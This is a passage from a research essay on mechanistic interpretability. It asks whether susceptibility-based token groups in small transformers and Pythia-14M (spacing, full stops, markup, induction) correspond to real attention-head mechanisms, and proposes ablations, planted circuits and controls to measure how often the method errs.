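Soft measures of length would not be enough for every task. To indent a line of code correctly, a model that has one token per space must produce exactly the right number of them. Suppose two files are identical except that one indents by four spaces and the other by eight. After a newline and four spaces, the next token should be code in the first file and a fifth space in the second. A rule based only on the last few tokens would make the same prediction for both, because those tokens are the same.

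If the small model's predictions differ correctly between the two files, it must combine information about the current run of spaces with information about earlier lines. Researchers could then adjust the text at the start so that both files have the same length, and patch one head at a time between them. Patching a head that carries the earlier indentation should shift the prediction one way, and patching it in the reverse direction should shift the prediction the other way. Researchers could also make the comparison at the third or fifth space, where a head that tracks the current run should make a difference.

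If the model gives a fifth space the same probability in both files, it doesn't count well enough to tell them apart. The fin would then reflect a rough response to long runs of spaces, and the name "counting" would be misleading, although the group could still have a single mechanism. Because Wang and colleagues think that the fin involves many heads, ablating one head at a time could easily miss the mechanism. Ablating progressively larger sets of heads and measuring the damage separately for short and long runs would be more informative.

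The best-understood counting mechanism in a language model is for a different task, breaking lines in fixed-width text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model tracks the number of characters since the last newline and compares it with the width of earlier lines to determine whether the next word will fit. They traced the computation using attribution graphs and the geometry of the activations, and intervened on the character count to check that it affects newline prediction.

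The line-breaking mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a useful model of what an explanation of the fin should include: a quantity that the network represents, the heads that compute it, the later step that uses it, and interventions on each. But it isn't evidence about the fin. Counting characters means adding up words of different lengths, whereas the fin concerns repetitions of much the same token. Claude 3.5 Haiku also has MLPs and many more layers, so it can build up and transform a count in ways that a two-layer attention-only model can't. Line breaking also requires comparing the count with a limit, and the fin's ordering gives no sign of such a comparison.

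Cluster 465 in Pythia-14M is a closer counterpart to line breaking. It consists of newlines in legal text wrapped to a fixed width. Gordon and colleagues note that Michaud and colleagues, who clustered using gradients, also found a group of newlines in text of limited length, so two methods based on the model's weights pick out similar tokens. The cluster's match to an autoencoder feature adds little evidence, because the same feature also matches a cluster of hyphens in dates and one of phrases like "don't".

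A simple behavioural test would show whether cluster 465 involves counting. One could wrap the same passage of legal text at 60 characters and at 80, and measure the probability of a newline after every word. If the most likely newline position shifts with the width of the earlier lines, the model is tracking length in some form. If the probability depends mostly on the last word or two, cluster 465 is a set of newlines in one kind of document, and there is no reason to look for a counter.

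Pythia's tokenizer also changes the problem for other spacing tokens. It has single tokens for long runs of spaces, so the model can often produce an entire indentation in one step. The model has separate clusters for indentations of four, eight, 16 and 24 spaces, and each width is a different token. To choose between the four-space and eight-space tokens, the model has to use the indentation of earlier lines or the number of open code blocks. It doesn't need to track how many spaces it has already produced.

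Four indentation clusters, including those for four and eight spaces, match the same autoencoder feature. That feature seems to mark indentation in general and can't explain how the model picks a width. A mechanism for the fin in the small model would therefore explain little about indentation in Pythia, even though both have the same label.

### Full stops and commas

Formatting has the weakest claim to be a natural group. Baker and colleagues did not include it among their six categories, and Wang and colleagues don't mention it when they describe the coloured bands in their plot. Word parts are missing from that description as well. In Pythia-14M, tokens with this label fall into many small clusters, and the split follows what a model would need in order to predict them:

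| Use of the full stop | Does it have a cluster? | What might be enough to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| After "U.S" in legal citations | Yes, two | The last few characters |
| Decimal point after 0 | Yes | The format of nearby numbers |
| End of a statement in generated maths problems | Yes, several | The template of the question |
| End of an ordinary sentence | No | Grammar and meaning over the whole sentence |

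The last row matters most. Gordon and colleagues mark ordinary sentence endings as a distinct region of their plot but list no cluster for them, so the clustering isolates full stops in rigid contexts and misses the use most people would consider typical. Similarly, there are clusters for commas between numbers, after "ECT" in Enron email addresses and after "e.g.", but it is hard to find one for the ordinary comma between clauses.

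The full stop in "U.S." and the one at the end of a sentence probably depend on different mechanisms. The first could come from an n-gram lookup like the one that completes a word, while the second requires the model to detect that a sentence is grammatically complete. A double dissociation between them would show that the label covers at least two mechanisms. The two kinds of full stop must be matched on starting loss, because the model will usually assign much higher probability to the one in the abbreviation.

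There is better evidence about how a full stop affects the next token. Gordon and colleagues list eight clusters of capitalised words that begin a sentence after a full stop, such as "However" and "These", and one cluster of newlines that follow a full stop. The model makes all these predictions at the full stop, so it must have information there about whether the paragraph is likely to continue. Researchers could test this by taking the activations at a full stop that ends a paragraph and patching them into a full stop in the middle of a paragraph in another text. If the prediction switches from a capitalised word to a newline, the activations carry that information. This would show how a model uses punctuation it has already read, but not how it predicts punctuation.

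### Markup and linked clusters

In HTML and LaTeX, the natural unit may instead be a sequence of clusters. Gordon and colleagues call two clusters linked when tokens in the second often have tokens from the first in their context. In HTML, the links follow the parts of the opening tag in order. The closing tag has its own sequence, with two clusters for the characters "</", one for the tag name and several for the final bracket.

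Some clusters appear in both sequences. Two of the clusters of ">" cover the end of an opening tag and the end of a closing one. This makes sense if the mechanism only has to detect that a tag's name is complete. The name inside a closing tag is harder, since it depends on an earlier token that may be far away. Tags can also be nested, so several simple mechanisms would give different answers:

| Text so far | Plain induction | Copy the latest opening tag | Respect the nesting |
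|---|---|---|---|
| `<b>word</` | no match | b | b |
| `<b><i>word</` | no match | i | i |
| `<b><i>word</i> more</` | i | i | b |

Plain induction fails on the first two lines because there is no earlier "</" to copy from. On the third, it finds the "</" before "i" and copies the wrong name. Only a mechanism that keeps track of open tags gets all three right. Testing Pythia-14M on many prompts like these would narrow down the possible mechanisms before anyone ablated a head. If the model got prompts like the third wrong about as often as a copying rule would, there would be no point in looking for a stack of open tags.

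LaTeX has a similar sequence, with clusters for opening dollar signs, then for commands such as "\frac" and the curly bracket after them, then for closing dollar signs. The same character opens and closes a formula, as with straight quotation marks, so to predict the closing one the model must distinguish text inside a formula from text outside it. Comparing "where $x" with "where (x" would show whether a head carries this information from the earlier symbol, since the first needs a closing dollar sign and the second a closing bracket. Adding a complete formula earlier in the text would test whether the mechanism ignores dollar signs that are already paired.

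Code blocks also form a sequence, from "if (" to an opening curly bracket to the indentation of the next line. This sequence spans two labelled categories, because the bracket is a delimiter and the indentation is spacing. If the model handles the sequence as a whole, a search for the mechanism of "spacing" or "delimiters" would cover only part of it.

These links are only descriptive. Gordon and colleagues don't report how often one cluster appears in another's contexts, and they don't intervene on the links. The order of clusters could also come entirely from the format of the text. In HTML, a name follows an angle bracket, so any method that separates the two tokens will produce linked clusters, whether or not the same heads predict both.

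Ablation could test whether clusters are better grouped by sequence or by category label. Researchers would measure how much more damage removing each head does to a cluster than to matched controls, which gives each cluster a profile across heads. They could then check whether two clusters from the same sequence, such as the opening curly bracket and the indentation after it, have more similar profiles than two clusters that share a label but come from different sequences, such as the indentation in code and the double space between multiple-choice options. If they do, sequences would be a better place to look for mechanisms than category labels. If neither grouping gives similar profiles, the clusters themselves are the largest units worth testing.

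## Does success on induction carry over to the other groups?

For most groups, the best reason to expect a mechanism is that the same method found the induction circuit. Wang and colleagues write that seeing known structures such as this circuit emerge "validates our approach". Baker and colleagues more cautiously conclude that "simple data analysis, in simple models, reveals simple patterns", and leave open whether more complex analysis would reveal complex structures in larger models. The induction result is solid, but induction was an easy case, and one success can't show how often the method fails.

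### What the induction result showed

Researchers identified the heads of the induction circuit before anyone computed a susceptibility. A prefix score measures how strongly a head attends from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier copy. Hoogland and colleagues, who trained the 3-million-weight model, used this score to track the induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7. A composition score measures how much a second-layer head relies on a first-layer head's output when choosing where to attend, and it links 1:6 and 1:7 to the previous-token heads, 0:1 and 0:4. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues used ablations to distinguish the induction heads from the other six second-layer heads.

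Baker and colleagues then analysed each layer's susceptibilities separately. The second axis has positive weights on these four heads and on 0:5, which mostly attends to the current token, and negative weights on the other eleven. Some split between positive and negative weights was inevitable, because the first axis weights all the heads about equally and the second must be perpendicular to it. Which heads fall on each side is informative, because a random split of the same sizes would match the circuit only once in 1,568 tries.

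Counting head 0:5 makes the match look slightly better than it is. The idealised induction circuit needs only a previous-token head and an induction head, but Wang and colleagues define the circuit to also include the current-token head, 0:5. Without 0:5, the axis picks out the four remaining heads plus an extra one, which would happen by chance about once in 261 tries.

The axis also matched the circuit in the other three training runs, which rules out luck:

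| Training run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads | Chance of a random match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 | 1 in 1,568 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 | 1 in 224 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 | 1 in 224 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 | 1 in 1,568 |

Random splits of the right sizes would match all four runs about once in 120 billion tries.

The match is less clean in other versions of the analysis. When Wang and colleagues put both layers into one table, the second axis had broadly positive weights in the first layer and negative weights in the second. The circuit's heads still stood out within their own layers, but the signs no longer separated them from the other heads. In Baker and colleagues' analysis of responses to whole datasets, the second axis had a strongly positive weight on only one of the circuit's three first-layer heads, 0:1. Even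 in the clean version, the axis explains very little variance, although its weights barely changed over ten fresh samples of tokens.

The axis recovers a list of heads, but it doesn't show how they connect or what each one does to the output. Researchers knew from the composition scores that the previous-token heads feed the induction heads. Baker and colleagues checked whether heads that express a token also tend to raise its logit directly. They found almost no relation, and the slope was positive for some heads and negative for others.

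The timing also matches. The average susceptibility of induction patterns begins to rise around step 2,000 and rises rapidly shortly before step 10,000. The composition scores also begin to rise around step 2,000, and they rise faster from around step 8,500. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when the prefix scores change most, the second axis's share of the variance among induction tokens grows from 2.3% to 6.4%.

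### Why the theory covers every group

The theoretical case for generalising is that every susceptibility vector is a sum of the model's responses to patterns in the data. The derivation is short. For one setting $w$ of the weights, imagine a table with a column for each context and a row for each next token, in which every cell holds the model's loss on that token. This table is a sum of fixed patterns, each pairing a context pattern α with a continuation pattern β. Let $\Phi_{\alpha\beta}(w)$ be the amount of each pattern in the table, and let $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ be the pattern's value in the cell for y after x. Then the loss in that cell is

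$$\ell_{xy}(w) = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\Phi_{\alpha\beta}(w).$$

Only $\Phi$ depends on the model's weights, and only $s$ depends on the token. The average loss $L(w)$ is a weighted average of the cells, so it is also a sum of the $\Phi_{\alpha\beta}$, with the same coefficients for every token. The susceptibility is minus the covariance of $\phi_C$ with $\ell_{xy} - L$, and the covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances. Therefore

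$$\chi^C_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\underbrace{\big(-\mathrm{Cov}[\phi_C,\ \Phi_{\alpha\beta}]\big)}_{\chi^C_{\alpha\beta}} \;-\; \bar{\chi}^C.$$

None of these steps is specific to induction, so the result applies equally to brackets, newlines and repeated words.

The same algebra works for any complete set of patterns, including randomly chosen ones, not just the modes of the data. The conclusion that groups reflect modes also requires assuming that the model responds strongly to only some modes and that the tokens in a group have most of their weight on a few of those.

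The toy example with three contexts ending in a full stop (one followed by a capital, one by a newline and one by either) shows how the weights work. Suppose that the contexts are equally common and that the third has an even chance of each continuation. To find the strength of each mode, one multiplies the table of probabilities by its transpose, with a factor of 1/3 for the frequency of each context:

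$$\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&\tfrac12\\0&1&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac{5}{12}&\tfrac{1}{12}\\\tfrac{1}{12}&\tfrac{5}{12}\end{pmatrix}$$

The result has eigenvalues of 1/2 for the sum of the two continuations and 1/3 for their difference. The singular values are their square roots, 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. The stronger mode, the average, gives each continuation a probability of 1/2 in every context. The weaker mode, the contrast, adds 1/2 to one continuation and subtracts 1/2 from the other in the first two contexts, and is zero in the third.

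The weights $s_{\alpha\beta}$ for each token follow from the same decomposition. In the column headings, the context pattern comes first and the continuation pattern second:

| Token in context | Average, average | Contrast, contrast | Average, contrast | Contrast, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital where a capital is certain | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Newline where a newline is certain | 0.71 | 0.87 | −0.71 | −0.87 |
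| Capital where either can follow | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Newline where either can follow | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |

The table omits the weights for a third context pattern, which has a singular value of zero.

Gordon and colleagues treat the matched pairings, in the first two columns, as particularly important because they measure the response to a single mode. The first two rows have identical matched weights, so if the model responded only to matched pairings, a certain capital and a certain newline would have the same susceptibility vector. In Pythia-14M, however, capitalised words and newlines after full stops fall into different clusters, an observation that prompted the toy example. The mixed pairings, or modes outside the example, must therefore separate them. This makes it less likely that each cluster reflects one dominant mode.

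### What the theory leaves out

Because the weights $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ come entirely from the data, two models could both have a bracket group even if one closes brackets with a single head and the other uses six. We have to identify the heads from the values in the vectors, and induction is the only group whose values have been confirmed exactly against an independent list of heads.

A vector also adds together the responses to different routes by which the model can predict a token. In a text that has already mentioned New York, "York" is predictable after the second "New" because the pair is common and because it has occurred before. The model could use a stored pair, the induction circuit or both. The rule for induction patterns excludes most such cases by leaving out common pairs, but the rules for brackets, spaces and formatting have no similar exclusion. For example, a closing bracket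 in a repeated line of code counts as a delimiter even if the model predicts it by copying the earlier line.

Induction itself fits the theory poorly. In a simplified copying task with 100 equally common contexts, each followed by its own token, the decomposition gives 100 modes with the same strength, 0.1. No single strong mode connects "cat" after one context with "dog" after another. These predictions share the operation that produces them. If susceptibilities still group induction patterns together, they are probably responding to the heads that do the copying.

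This is a better reason than the general formula to trust the method on other groups, because a single strong pattern in the data can't explain the grouping. It isn't conclusive, though, since real induction patterns share other properties, such as a tendency to occur late in long documents, where more pairs of tokens have already appeared.

There is also some evidence that the heads' responses depend on context outside induction. Baker and colleagues found that, in text from the discussion site Hacker News, head 1:7 has positive susceptibilities for slashes in web addresses and negative ones for slashes between alternatives, as in "saving/committing". But 1:7 is an induction head, and its role in predicting slashes is unknown. So we can't tell from a head's response to a group whether the head does the same job there as in its known circuit.

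### Why induction was an easier case

The induction label depends on how a token relates to the earlier text. Almost any string can qualify, so similar output vectors can't explain the match. The delimiter, spacing and formatting labels depend on the strings themselves, so an equally clean match for one of these groups would be weaker evidence that susceptibilities track a computation.

The algorithm for induction can also be stated in one sentence, and researchers can turn it into a score to test any head. For word pieces or full stops, they would first have to work out what to score.

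The induction circuit uses only five of the 16 heads, so an axis could separate them from the rest. Wang and colleagues point out that the most prominent structures in their analysis are different, since the first axis involves all the heads and the spacing fin is "not obviously encoded by a small subset of heads". The induction heads also form fairly abruptly, so researchers can compare the model before and after, whereas the fin develops gradually while much else in the model is changing.

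The researchers also had the list of heads before they looked at the axis. Without it, the axis would have been much harder to interpret, because it has two ends. Five heads express induction patterns and suppress word endings, and the other eleven do the reverse. The susceptibilities alone don't show that the five are a circuit and the eleven are the remainder, so someone who had never heard of induction heads might have reported an eleven-head circuit for word endings. Six of those eleven do help with common sequences, according to the earlier ablations, but no independent evidence shows that all eleven work together.

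The induction result is weaker evidence for the groups in Pythia-14M, because it comes from principal axes in a two-layer model, while Gordon and colleagues found these groups by clustering. They sort their clusters into grammar, mathematics, code, formatting and fixed phrases, with no class for repeated sequences. So clustering has not yet been shown to recover induction, as the principal axes have.

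A single success doesn't rule out a success rate as low as one group in 20, because a method with that rate would still succeed on its first attempt 5% of the time. The four training runs add little evidence, because they repeat the same test on the same architecture and kind of data. To show with 95% confidence that the method works more than 80% of the time, it would have to succeed on 14 different mechanisms without a failure.

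The match was much weaker in the second test, on closing brackets. The other groups are more like brackets than induction, because their labels depend on strings and they probably mix several prediction problems. Their results will therefore probably be closer to the bracket result, a list of heads that includes some relevant ones. Such a list would help researchers decide which heads to ablate, but it wouldn't identify a mechanism.

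### How to measure an error rate

To find out how often susceptibilities identify the right heads, researchers need cases where they already know which heads are right. One option is to build models with planted circuits. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that no established method produces unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers, and builds on InterpBench, a collection of transformers whose circuits are known by construction.

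Each InterpBench model starts as a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. A compiler called Tracr turns the program into weights. A training method then produces a new transformer with the same circuit but weights more like those of an ordinary model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* adds new pairs of models and tasks, for a total of 25 cases for cross-validation and 16 held-out cases, and keeps related cases together so that near-copies don't inflate the results.

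Testing susceptibility groups would require a different design, because a model that performs one task has only one mechanism to find. Researchers could instead train a transformer on several tasks, with a planted circuit for each, and vary the data and the mechanism separately:

| Planted design | If vectors follow the mechanism | If vectors follow only the data |
|---|---|---|
| Different data patterns, same heads | One group | Several groups |
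| Same data pattern, with different heads depending on a cue that has no effect on the next token | Two groups | One group |

Moving a circuit to different heads in a second model, with the same data, would test whether the predicted heads change accordingly.

Besides induction, other known circuits in ordinary models can serve as further positive controls, including the bracket circuit in Pythia-1B, the end-year circuit in GPT-2 small and the subject–verb agreement circuits in Pythia-70M. Researchers also need a control for positive susceptibilities, since "suppression" covers both tokens a head pushes down and tokens it ignores. Baker and colleagues mention a suitable one, a head in GPT-2 small that actively inhibits copying. If that head's susceptibilities are no more positive for the tokens it inhibits than for tokens it leaves alone, positive values are a poor guide to which tokens a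 head pushes down.

However, circuits in ordinary models are an imperfect standard for checking susceptibilities. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, notes that the choice between zero, mean and resampled ablation affects whether a circuit counts as faithful and can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. The toolkit therefore reports several checks instead of one number. For the same reason, it would be better to compare susceptibilities with components that several kinds of ablation all identify.

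Two circuits can also look different and carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tests this on literal copying, a task close to induction. It extracts 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, with separate circuits for tokens in four frequency bands and for a control sampled by frequency. Connections found for one band also worked for the others, although the circuits appeared to specialise by frequency. In the models above 70 million weights, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands confirmed that they were interchangeable, and a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement showed the same pattern.

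Two clusters with different susceptibilities across heads might therefore still share a mechanism. Researchers could use the copying task to measure how often this happens, by computing susceptibilities for copied tokens from each frequency band and clustering them with the rest of the sample. Every cluster boundary that separates rare copied tokens from common ones would be a false split.

Negative controls measure the opposite error, finding a mechanism where there is none. Groups that share a real cluster's next tokens but come from other contexts would again be useful, as would groups based on something irrelevant, such as whether a token is at an odd position in its document. Researchers would run the whole procedure on each control, from ranking the heads to ablating them, and count any mechanism they found as a false alarm. Building these groups takes little compute because it reuses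 existing vectors. If 59 of them produced no false alarms, the false-alarm rate would be below 5% with 95% confidence.

The share of reported mechanisms that are real depends on both error rates and on how many groups have a dedicated mechanism. Suppose that 30 of 100 groups depend on a few dedicated heads. A procedure that detects 80% of these, and wrongly reports a mechanism for 10% of the others, would report 24 real mechanisms and seven false ones, so 77% of its reports would be correct. If only ten groups had such heads, it would report eight real mechanisms and nine false ones.

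Planted circuits would probably make the method look better than it is, because compiled programs are tidier than language. Artificial strings of brackets did the same for learning coefficients. Known circuits in ordinary models are more realistic, but there are few of them, and most are for tasks with short algorithms that are easy to state. An error rate based on those circuits would be a better guide to groups like induction than to groups like full stops.
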